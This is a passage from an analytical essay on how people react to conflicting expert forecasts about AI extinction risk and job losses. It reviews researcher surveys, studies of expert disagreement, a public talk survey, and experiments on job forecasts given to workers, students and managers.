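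AI Impacts surveyed more broadly, inviting everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, 51%, or about 760 people, gave a probability of at least 10%. The other invited researchers might have answered similarly, or many of them might have thought the subject too silly to spend time on. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings, caused partly by the project's own terse descriptions. On the other side, Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew from.

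Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey frames its question about extinction. A separate study, which Portfolio also describes, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos. But an editor can present researchers as alarmed or unalarmed by choosing which survey to cite.

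An average of experts' estimates leaves out experts who decline to give one. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers for the chance that, before 2050, advanced AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg said 60 to 80%, and others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Another group, which a median of the percentages would omit, said too little is known to give any estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that answer correct.

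## How audiences react when experts disagree

Few people read surveys of AI researchers. Most hear two or three experts contradict each other on the news. They might then believe whoever spoke last, settle on a view in between, or stop paying attention. A pollster can easily mistake one of these reactions for another. If a woman says the chance of human extinction from AI is 50%, she may have just come from a persuasive talk, or she may have picked a number between an alarmed expert's estimate and a calm one's. She may also have no idea and mean only that it could go either way.

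Some of the best evidence on how people react when experts disagree comes from topics other than AI, because researchers were studying the question long before AI became a public worry.

### Vague agreement or precise conflict

Suppose two doctors both tell a patient that an operation has a 25 to 75% chance of success. Another patient hears 25% from one doctor and 75% from the other. The patients have roughly the same information about the operation, but the second also knows that her doctors disagree. *Conflict aversion* is a preference for a vague answer that experts agree on over precise answers that conflict.

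Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found in three studies that people's preference for sources that agree on something vague over sources that conflict depended on what the experts were predicting. People markedly preferred vague agreement when the outcome was good, but their preferences split almost evenly when it was bad. They leaned towards conflicting sources when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely, perhaps because disagreement leaves room to hope that the gloomier expert is wrong. Whether the outcome was good or bad, people found conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspicious of the sources and puts them in the uncomfortable position of having to disagree with at least one.

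If people react to AI in the same way, conflicting forecasts about cures will bother them more than conflicting forecasts about extinction, but both would damage the experts' credibility.

The preference for vague estimates over conflicting ones also seems to depend on seeing the two side by side. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants who chose between a gamble with uncertain odds and a small, certain sum of money treated conflicting odds from two sources the same as vague odds. But when they had to choose between a conflicting gamble and an equivalent vague one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. People who follow the AI debate rarely get that choice, because they hear conflicting numbers without being offered an agreed range instead.

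In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, what they would charge to insure a house against a fire, flood or hurricane that would cost the insurer $100,000. Two firms that model risks supplied the annual probability. In one version both firms said 1%, in another both said somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, and in the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each participant saw all three versions, each with a different hazard. The table gives the geometric mean of their premiums for a one-year contract.

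| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5 to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged 25 to 30% more under either kind of uncertainty, conflict between the firms or vagueness. Conflict raised the price only 4.5% more than vagueness did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For fire, the insurers charged less for conflict than for vagueness.

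Even the 25% may have little to do with a dislike of uncertainty. An insurer who averages 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which makes the expected loss $1,250 instead of $1,000 and justifies a premium 25% higher. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found a surcharge, but they put the average loss at $1,125, so they corrected for only half the difference. The comparison between conflict and vagueness doesn't have this problem, because the average is the same in both.

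The insurers' opinions of the modelling firms varied more than their prices. All 26 insurers who saw both firms give a 1% chance of fire thought the firms competent, but only 15 of the 25 who saw them disagree did. For hurricanes, the share who thought the firms competent was about the same whether the firms agreed on 1% (66%) or disagreed (69%). Insurers have long records of house fires, so they expect competent modellers to reach the same number. Hurricane forecasts rely on climate models, which give different results under slightly different assumptions. About half of the insurers found it unusual for two firms to give the same figure for hurricanes.

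Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are based on even less data than hurricane forecasts. People who know this have little reason to think worse of AI experts for disagreeing. But people who expect the experts to know the answer, as insurers know the rate of house fires, will conclude that some of them are bad at their jobs.

### What people blame for the disagreement

In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) recruited 342 Americans online and asked each to rate seven forecasts from a set of 56 on subjects such as crime, terrorism, health and the economy. The forecasts included whether terrorists would bring down an airliner within six months and the rate of violent crime in 50 years. Participants rated how much they expected experts to disagree about each forecast, how competent and biased the experts were, and how complex and random the subject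 was.

People with little education, and people who said they knew little about a subject, tended to attribute expert disagreement to incompetence. Those who said they knew a lot tended to blame bias from money or ideology. The most educated and cognitively able were the most likely to blame the complexity and randomness of the world. However, the researchers inferred these explanations from correlations between people's ratings across the forecasts. If people expected more disagreement on subjects where they thought experts were less competent, the researchers counted that as blaming incompetence, whether or not those people would have given that explanation themselves.

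*Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement*, a slide presentation of the study, reports that how far ahead a forecast looked didn't explain how much disagreement people expected. This matters for AI because most of the important forecasts look decades ahead. People who expect experts to agree as much about 2076 as about next spring will be too quick to think something is wrong with the experts when they disagree.

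In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) gave 605 Americans a short account of a real dispute about rising sea levels, marijuana or dark matter, then asked them to rate 30 possible causes of scientific disagreement from 1 (never a cause) to 5 (almost always). The causes fell into three groups: methods and competence, interests and values, and complexity and uncertainty. Average ratings for every group and every dispute lay between 3.09 and 3.51, a little above "sometimes", so people had no single favourite explanation. Those who rated one group highly also tended to rate the others highly.

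Education made no significant difference here, unlike in the earlier study. In a follow-up with 373 other Americans, people who distrusted science in general were more likely to see interests and values behind disputes about salt and nanotechnology.

Participants also failed to distinguish between some causes of disagreement. Those who thought scientists disagreed because they used different methods usually also blamed some scientists' lower competence. Nor did participants separate a scientist's hope of money or promotion from his political or personal values. These distinctions matter a great deal in the AI dispute. For example, the two sides of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study differed in method, but neither seemed incompetent. Coxon's resignation suggests strong values more than a financial motive.

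What people blame for a disagreement between experts could affect what they do next. Someone who blames incompetence should sensibly look for a better expert, and someone who blames money should discount whoever profits. Someone who thinks the question is hard should distrust every precise answer, including the one she likes. But whether people respond this way is a guess, and Dieckmann and colleagues list the effect of such beliefs on decisions as an open question.

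### Values and the choice of experts

People's explanations also varied with their politics. In the dispute about sea levels, conservatives rated all three groups of causes as more common than liberals did, and the gap was widest for interests and values. The correlation between political leaning and ratings of interests and values was 0.22, so political leaning accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. For dark matter, which no party campaigns on, the same correlation was a little weaker, at 0.15.

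Values can also influence whom people regard as an expert. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues reported in 2011 that Americans were more likely to accept a scientist with impressive credentials as an expert when his conclusion suited their values. People with opposing values can therefore follow different scientists while sincerely believing that they are following the experts. This finding gives some support to Levy's suspicion that laypeople use criteria such as credentials mainly to extend trust they already have.

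Partisanship could become a bigger problem for AI. Climate change divides Americans by party, and people can often guess what their side thinks without reading any science. The dispute about superintelligence has had less time to divide people this way, though Sanders and Trump have already taken very different positions. If voters start to treat p(doom), their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, as a sign of party loyalty, fewer of them will change their minds even when the evidence is good.

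### Two quotations and a thousand researchers

Journalists often report a dispute by quoting one expert from each side, which can give *false balance*, the impression that opinion is evenly divided when it isn't. In 2016, Canadian psychologist Derek Koehler tested this effect by telling participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts than those who were given only the count. The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows* reports that this distortion can occur without strong feelings about the issue. Strong feelings, about a carbon tax for example, would complicate matters further.

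Readers get many opportunities to make this mistake. Time cites a 2013 study of news in nine countries, in which experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television. He also says that reporters who knowingly quote people who are mistaken produce bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth.

That charge fits a debate about superintelligence less well than one between a climate scientist and someone who denies that the climate is warming, because experts on AI really are divided and no reporter knows which side is mistaken. But a pair of guests may still misrepresent how the experts are divided. If a producer invites the two extremes, Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero, a viewer who tries to be moderate by settling on the middle would come away with about 50%, far above the 10% given by the median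 researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey.

The viewer's midpoint depends on which guests the producer picks. If the producer replaced Yampolskiy with someone who says 10%, her midpoint would be 5%. Compromising protects her from the most extreme guest only if the producer chose the guests fairly. Printing the survey results beside the quotations might help, but Koehler's participants already had the full count, and the quotations still distorted their impression.

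### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections Kestin had collected beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align than other AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

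Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They used AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but told people to assume that companies continue developing AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

Their average answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose between ranges such as "40–60%" and "60–80%", and each median is the midpoint of a range, so a few people moving from one range to the next could shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

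How much people changed their views depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments. One person had heard nothing about them, and the table covers the others.

| Had heard or read | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
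| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so their differences arose during the evening. After an hour, the newcomers were more worried, and their confidence in their answers had risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience.

We can't conclude much from so few self-described experts, since the 20% who moved down were only two people. If moves up and down were equally likely, two people would both move down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found Kestin's objections more convincing, but another possibility is that people who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

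The newcomers' reaction is harder to dismiss as chance, but it has several possible explanations. They may have heard a good argument for the first time and sensibly changed their estimates. They may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. A careful listener expects a man who wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue for danger, and should be about as likely to find his case weaker than expected as stronger. None of the 15 lowered their estimates, but they all heard the same talk, and it may have been better than they expected.

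The audience wasn't typical either, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey leaves out people who answered only once. They include 40 who answered before the event but not after it, some of whom may have been unimpressed. There was also no comparison group that heard a different speaker. So the results show that one side's case can shift the views of newcomers who came to hear it, but not that this case is stronger than the other side's.

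### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics of the AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading false information or making biased decisions about jobs and loans. This argument assumes that people who worry more about one risk will worry less about others.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured the public's concerns, so they can't rule out that politicians have time for only one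 of the two problems.

### What the public expects from AI

Most people don't attend talks about superintelligence, so surveys of the general public give a better idea of what ordinary people expect. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024. They received 1,026 replies, from about a quarter of those invited. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes.

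| Outcome | Expect it to happen |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major rise in unemployment | 40.9% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% |

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. This suggests that many people answered each question separately and didn't work from one picture of the future. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a superintelligence might be unable to do physical work such as plumbing.

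A statistical analysis sorted the respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. The largest, 47%, were optimists. Nearly all of them expected medical breakthroughs, and only 11% of them expected AI to escape control. Sceptics, who expected little benefit or harm, made up 11% of respondents. The remaining 42% expected both large benefits and large harms. Of this group, 81% foresaw medical breakthroughs and 65% foresaw superintelligent machines beyond human control. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, because by one measure, four groups fit the data better than three.

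This ambivalent group expects AI to change a great deal, for better and for worse, as Amodei does. A newspaper that averaged their hopes and fears would make them look like moderates who expect little change. People with higher education were more likely to be optimists than to belong to either of the other groups, but the survey can't show whether education made them hopeful or whether educated people expect to benefit from AI.

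Academic experts tend to be more hopeful about AI than the public is. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. The two groups largely agreed about AI in medical diagnosis and about criminals using it, but differed more over letting it decide court cases or political questions. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* also reports that experts and the public differ widely on whether AI will raise productivity and whether it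 will think on its own.

The public doesn't simply adopt the experts' average view. Some of the gap between public and expert opinion probably comes from values rather than ignorance, since someone can know exactly how an AI judge works and still object to it.

People may also support precautions against a disaster they don't expect. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without thinking extinction likely, so a politician would be wrong to treat the result as a forecast.

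All of these surveys of the general public came before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and the weeks of coverage that followed may have changed people's views a good deal.

### Which reaction the evidence supports

There is some evidence that people believe the speaker in front of them, but mainly when the subject is new to them. The Harvard newcomers moved towards Soares's view, while most of those who knew the arguments well kept their own. The participants in the 2023 study barely changed theirs either. The first persuasive speaker may therefore matter more than the last, because later speakers face an audience that is already harder to persuade. The Harvard audience didn't hear from a sceptic afterwards, so the survey can't show whether their new estimates would have lasted if they had.

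The evidence that people settle on the middle is weaker. The insurers' average premiums are roughly what someone would charge after averaging the two firms' estimates and adding a margin. But when the firms disagreed, half of the insurers charged at least $1,925, and $2,000 would cover the expected loss if the more pessimistic firm was right. So many insurers seem to have prepared for something close to the worse estimate. That is prudent for a company that would have to pay the claims, but it is little evidence of which firm they believed. A voter or worker who hears conflicting forecasts about AI might likewise take precautions against a danger she thinks unlikely.

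Surveys are bad at detecting people who have stopped paying attention, because those people are the least likely to respond. Three quarters of the Swedes whom Fors Connolly and colleagues invited didn't reply, though people ignore surveys for many reasons. Those who did reply had to say whether AI would or would not lead to each of six outcomes, so someone who had given up on the subject could have answered "will not" every time and been counted as a sceptic. The Harvard survey labelled the range from 40 to 60% "roughly a coin flip", an answer that someone could have chosen after weighing the arguments or as a guess.

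None of these studies of AI gave laypeople two conflicting forecasts and measured what they believed afterwards. An experiment could do this fairly cheaply. One group would read an expert who puts the risk at 20% and then one who puts it at 0.1%, and another group would read them in the opposite order. If people believe whichever expert they read last, the two groups' estimates will be far apart, but if they settle on the middle, the order won't matter. The researchers would also need to offer "I don't know" as an answer and let participants choose whether to read more, because otherwise people who had lost interest would still have to give a number.

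## How workers and students respond to forecasts about jobs

Researchers can study forecasts about jobs more directly than forecasts about extinction. They can ask workers, students and managers what they plan to do after hearing a job forecast, and later check employment records to see what happened to the jobs.

### The forecasts a worker hears

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, reported that he hoped to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. The forecast period ends in May 2030, but "could" doesn't specify how likely the outcome is. Amodei also sees no contradiction between mass unemployment and abundance, and described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year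 and a fifth of people have no job.

Amodei changed his emphasis more than once in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in January Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. A worker's idea of what Amodei predicts therefore depends on which of these remarks she read.

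Banks and international bodies mostly expect much less disruption. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Amodei's figure with that of Goldman Sachs, which expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so even the low end of Amodei's range would mean a rise more than ten times as large as the one Goldman Sachs expects.

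Academic economists are less sure than Goldman Sachs. In May 2026 a University of Chicago centre asked a panel of them whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, with answers weighted by confidence, almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. Nearly 70% agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain, so most economists probably couldn't tell a student which degree is safe.

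Headlines rarely convey the uncertainty in job forecasts. In September 2026, Anthropic outlined how the American job market could change under three levels of disruption. The headline of Jassem's (2026) report, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years*, gives a single figure.

### What the employment records show

The best-known evidence of early damage to jobs comes from a Stanford University study. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

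The 19% is the gap in employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations. A 19% gap would then put the more exposed occupations at 89, a fall of 11%, and the rest of the gap would come from growth in the less exposed ones. Firms can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

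Critics have suggested that rising interest rates caused the decline instead. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply from March 2022, and companies that had been expanding on cheap money, many of them in technology, stopped hiring. Some critics also think the decline began too soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for AI to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accept that interest rates affect overall employment, but see little evidence that rates explain why the decline was so concentrated in entry-level hiring.

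According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Their findings make it less likely that the gap is a quirk of one payroll company's customers. The timing supports the critics, though, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. But the gap has kept widening since August 2025, well after the Federal Reserve began to cut rates, which is not what a simple interest-rate explanation would predict.

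Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, concluded in July 2026 that government data showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. This finding is calmer than his chief executive's warnings, but it isn't clearly against Anthropic's interests, since a company that sells AI to employers may also benefit from reassuring people.

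McCrory's result and the Stanford gap are compatible. Young people are a small part of the workforce, and McCrory noted that hiring had weakened for those in exposed roles. American statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in any occupation's unemployment.

### Warnings given to the public and to students

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people take a forecast more seriously. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date.

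According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that participants barely changed their views on when job losses would occur, and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible.

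That explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't show that a distant date frightens people more than a near one. One version's effect can be statistically significant while another's narrowly misses, even if the two effects are almost the same. The experiment is better evidence that moving the date closer by decades makes little difference.

Zhang found something similar before ChatGPT existed. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) describes three experiments in which making people more aware of automation at work did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

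Information can also reduce worry. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. When the researchers gave a random part of the sample scientific findings on the likely effects, concern fell, though the response depended on people's prior beliefs.

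An early experiment on students had a more puzzling result. In *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, Huseynov (2023) asked 716 American students to estimate their starting salary and the chance that it would be above the graduate median of $59,600. About half then read optimistic excerpts from a magazine article on ChatGPT and work, and the rest read pessimistic ones. Afterwards, students' estimates of that chance averaged about 90% of their earlier estimates in the pessimistic group and about 96% in the optimistic group. Expected salaries didn't change in either group.

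A student who becomes less certain about her future salary can lower her estimated chance of earning more than the $59,600 median, even if she expects the same salary as before. Suppose she expects $65,000 and thinks her salary has about a two-in-three chance of falling within $10,000 of that. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, her estimated chance of earning more than the median is about 71%. If the range doubles to $20,000 either way, the chance falls to 61%. Huseynov also suspects that students were unsure how AI would affect their pay.

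Every student in this experiment read about AI. Without a group that read about something else, Huseynov couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the texts and how much from answering the same question twice.

### Numbers given to workers

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, reports a spring 2024 survey of full-time employees in the United States and Japan, with 4,144 responses. One group read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another read the same sentence with 47%. Neither message named the study or gave a date.

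Both numbers came from estimates of the share of work *exposed* to automation, meaning work that machines could in principle do. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they feared people would interpret "exposed" in different ways. "Replaced" is clearer, but it makes an estimate of what machines could do read much more like a forecast of job losses. Newspapers often make the same change, so the experiment's wording probably resembles what workers read.

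Before reading the message, the typical worker in both countries expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five. Afterwards, people moved their estimates towards the expert's number. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site that helped run the study, reports that Japanese workers moved their one-year estimates only about 3% of the way, and that people moved further on longer-term estimates. The lab suggests that people rely more on experts when they are less certain themselves. A simpler reason may be that the message gave no date, so its claim about "the future" had little bearing on next year.

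Even these small changes affected what Japanese workers planned to do. Each additional percentage point in the one-year estimate made them 4.9 points more inclined to use generative AI at work. Reading 47% instead of 14% would have raised the estimate by about one point (3% of the 33-point difference) and that inclination by roughly five points. American workers became more pessimistic about the demand for their labour, especially if they were highly educated, but no more interested in using or learning about AI. One possible reason is that 69% of the Americans already used AI privately, compared with 31% of the Japanese.

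For *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility* (2026), Heß and Miano surveyed 4,506 full-time workers in Germany, starting in November 2024. They told some of those in highly automatable occupations what share of their tasks machines could do, and gave them the corresponding share for two similar occupations with higher median pay. Workers who received no information put their chance of looking for a job in one of those occupations within a year at 14% on average. The information raised this by about five percentage points.

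Telling people about pay or training requirements in the other occupations raised the chance by 3.4 points. Adding the automation figures to either message raised the total effect to only about five points, so the warning added little for workers who already had a practical reason to consider moving. The effects were still visible nine months later. These are effects on intentions, but Heß and Miano have linked the answers to employment records and will be able to see who actually moves.

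### Information given to managers and employers

Workers' prospects also depend on how the people who hire them respond. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. One covered evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

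The displacement video made managers less willing to adopt AI or recommend it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it were less willing than the average manager who saw the neutral video. Managers who saw the displacement video also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't planning to replace people with software. Merritt and colleagues think the managers were trying to preserve the status quo. The productivity video had no clear average effect.

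In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) sent a survey to more than 80,000 email addresses from Germany's official register of tax advisers. They asked how much of the work in four tax occupations machines could do, then showed some respondents a federal research institute's scores, which ranged from 57% of core tasks for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. Employers had guessed much lower, and those who saw the scores raised their estimates, particularly for the less skilled jobs.

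The employers didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and Germany's largest collection of job advertisements showed no change in their vacancies. They did expect higher revenue and profits, and planned more training. German tax advisers charge fees set by a fixed schedule, so a firm with faster clerks earns more by taking on more clients. Clerks had also been hard to find for years. An employer can therefore believe that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks and still want to keep the clerk.

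### Why some information changes minds

The table compares the experiments that report the clearest contrast between answers that moved and answers that didn't.

| Who received the information | What they learned | What changed | What didn't clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | A year when AI would threaten jobs in general | Concern about unemployment, with all dates combined | Expected dates and policy views |
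| American students | Good or bad news about AI and work | Stated chance of an above-median salary | Expected salary |
| American and Japanese workers | A share of all jobs that AI could replace | Estimates of that share; in Japan, plans to use AI | In the United States, plans to use AI |
| German workers | How automatable their own and two other occupations are | Plans to look for work in those two | Plans to look for work in their own occupation |
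| German tax advisers | How automatable their employees' jobs are | Estimates of automation, profit forecasts and training plans | Hiring plans and vacancies |

People changed an estimate most readily when the message contained a figure for the thing they were estimating. Some may only have repeated a number they had just read, but that can't easily explain the German workers' answers nine months later.

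New information also seems to matter more than familiar information. Only 13% of the managers had expected AI mainly to displace workers, so the displacement video presented a view most of them didn't hold. More than 70% already felt positive about AI, which may be why a video about its benefits had so little effect. Among the German workers, most of the response to the automation figures came from those who had underestimated the risk to their own occupation. By 2024 most Americans had probably heard that AI threatened jobs, and another predicted date added little.

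The information also bears more directly on some decisions than on others. A worker who learns that a similar occupation pays better and is harder to automate has an obvious reason to look for jobs in it. Support for a universal basic income depends on a person's views about taxes, work and government, and a forecast of when jobs will be automated doesn't address these views. Hiring likewise depends on how many clients a firm has and whether it can find staff.

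Several differences between the studies may explain why managers cut their staffing plans and tax advisers didn't. The managers saw evidence about job losses and answered general questions a few minutes later, whereas the tax advisers saw a technical score and already had plenty of work booked. Researchers also checked the tax advisers' real vacancies, but nobody knows whether the managers acted on their answers. The studies also differ in country, occupation and year, so these explanations are tentative until someone varies the features within one experiment.

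### Workers' fears and the labour data

Outside experiments, many American workers already think they could lose their jobs to AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 people between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years. Estimates varied widely. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, while a tenth of those who did put it above 50%.

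Workers who used AI more were more afraid of losing their jobs. Those who used it ten more hours a week rated their chance of job loss 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. More fearful workers were more likely to use AI for programming and design, while less fearful workers were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn what AI can replace by watching it do their work. Workers who fear for their jobs may also use AI more to keep up, which could explain some of the link. Quartz (2026) reports that, in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, fears of unemployment are now concentrated among educated, higher-income Americans, who have usually felt safest.

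Hartley and colleagues then looked for the job losses by comparing occupations that language models could speed up a lot with those they could speed up less, before and after ChatGPT's release. For every ten-point increase in predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers moving into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

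The researchers could rule out a rise of more than about 0.37 percentage points in that monthly share. But the share is normally only about 1.1%, so a rise of that size would mean that about a third more people were losing their jobs each month. The data therefore rule out mass layoffs, but not losses that workers in exposed occupations would notice. The estimates also combine all ages, so they don't contradict the Stanford finding about 22- to 25-year-olds.

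One check gave a different result. When the team used Anthropic's measure of exposure, postings fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted AI use, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The team distrusts this result because the measure is based on who actually uses AI, and firms may turn to AI when they are already short of money and cutting jobs.

Hartley and colleagues write that workers' fears "are not borne out", but their data end too early to support such a strong conclusion. They first asked all workers the question in March 2026, so the answers cover the period up to March 2028. Their data on postings end in February 2025 and their data on job losses in November 2025. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are wrong or just early.

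The same difficulty applies to Amodei's forecast. Suppose someone is sure that unemployment will first reach 10% between May 2026 and May 2030, and considers every month equally likely. By June 2026 only one of the 48 months had passed, so she would have given a 98% chance that unemployment would still be below 10%. Someone who expects no surge would have said nearly 100%. June's unemployment rate of 4.2% is therefore very weak evidence for either view. If unemployment has stayed below 10% until May 2028, the evidence will favour the second person's view by 2 to 1, and if it has stayed there until May 2029, by 4 to 1.

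Unemployment doesn't usually jump from 4% to 10% in a month, so early signs are somewhat more informative than this calculation suggests. If firms were about to replace office workers on a large scale, hiring would probably weaken first. The gap for young workers fits that pattern, but the steady unemployment rate among exposed workers fits it less well. Still, American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, so a steady rate in 2026 doesn't rule out a sharp rise by 2029. McCrory said in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His forecast covers only that year, so he and Amodei could both be right.

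### Radiologists since 2016

One famous forecast about a profession is now ten years old. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would outperform them within five years, but said it might take ten.

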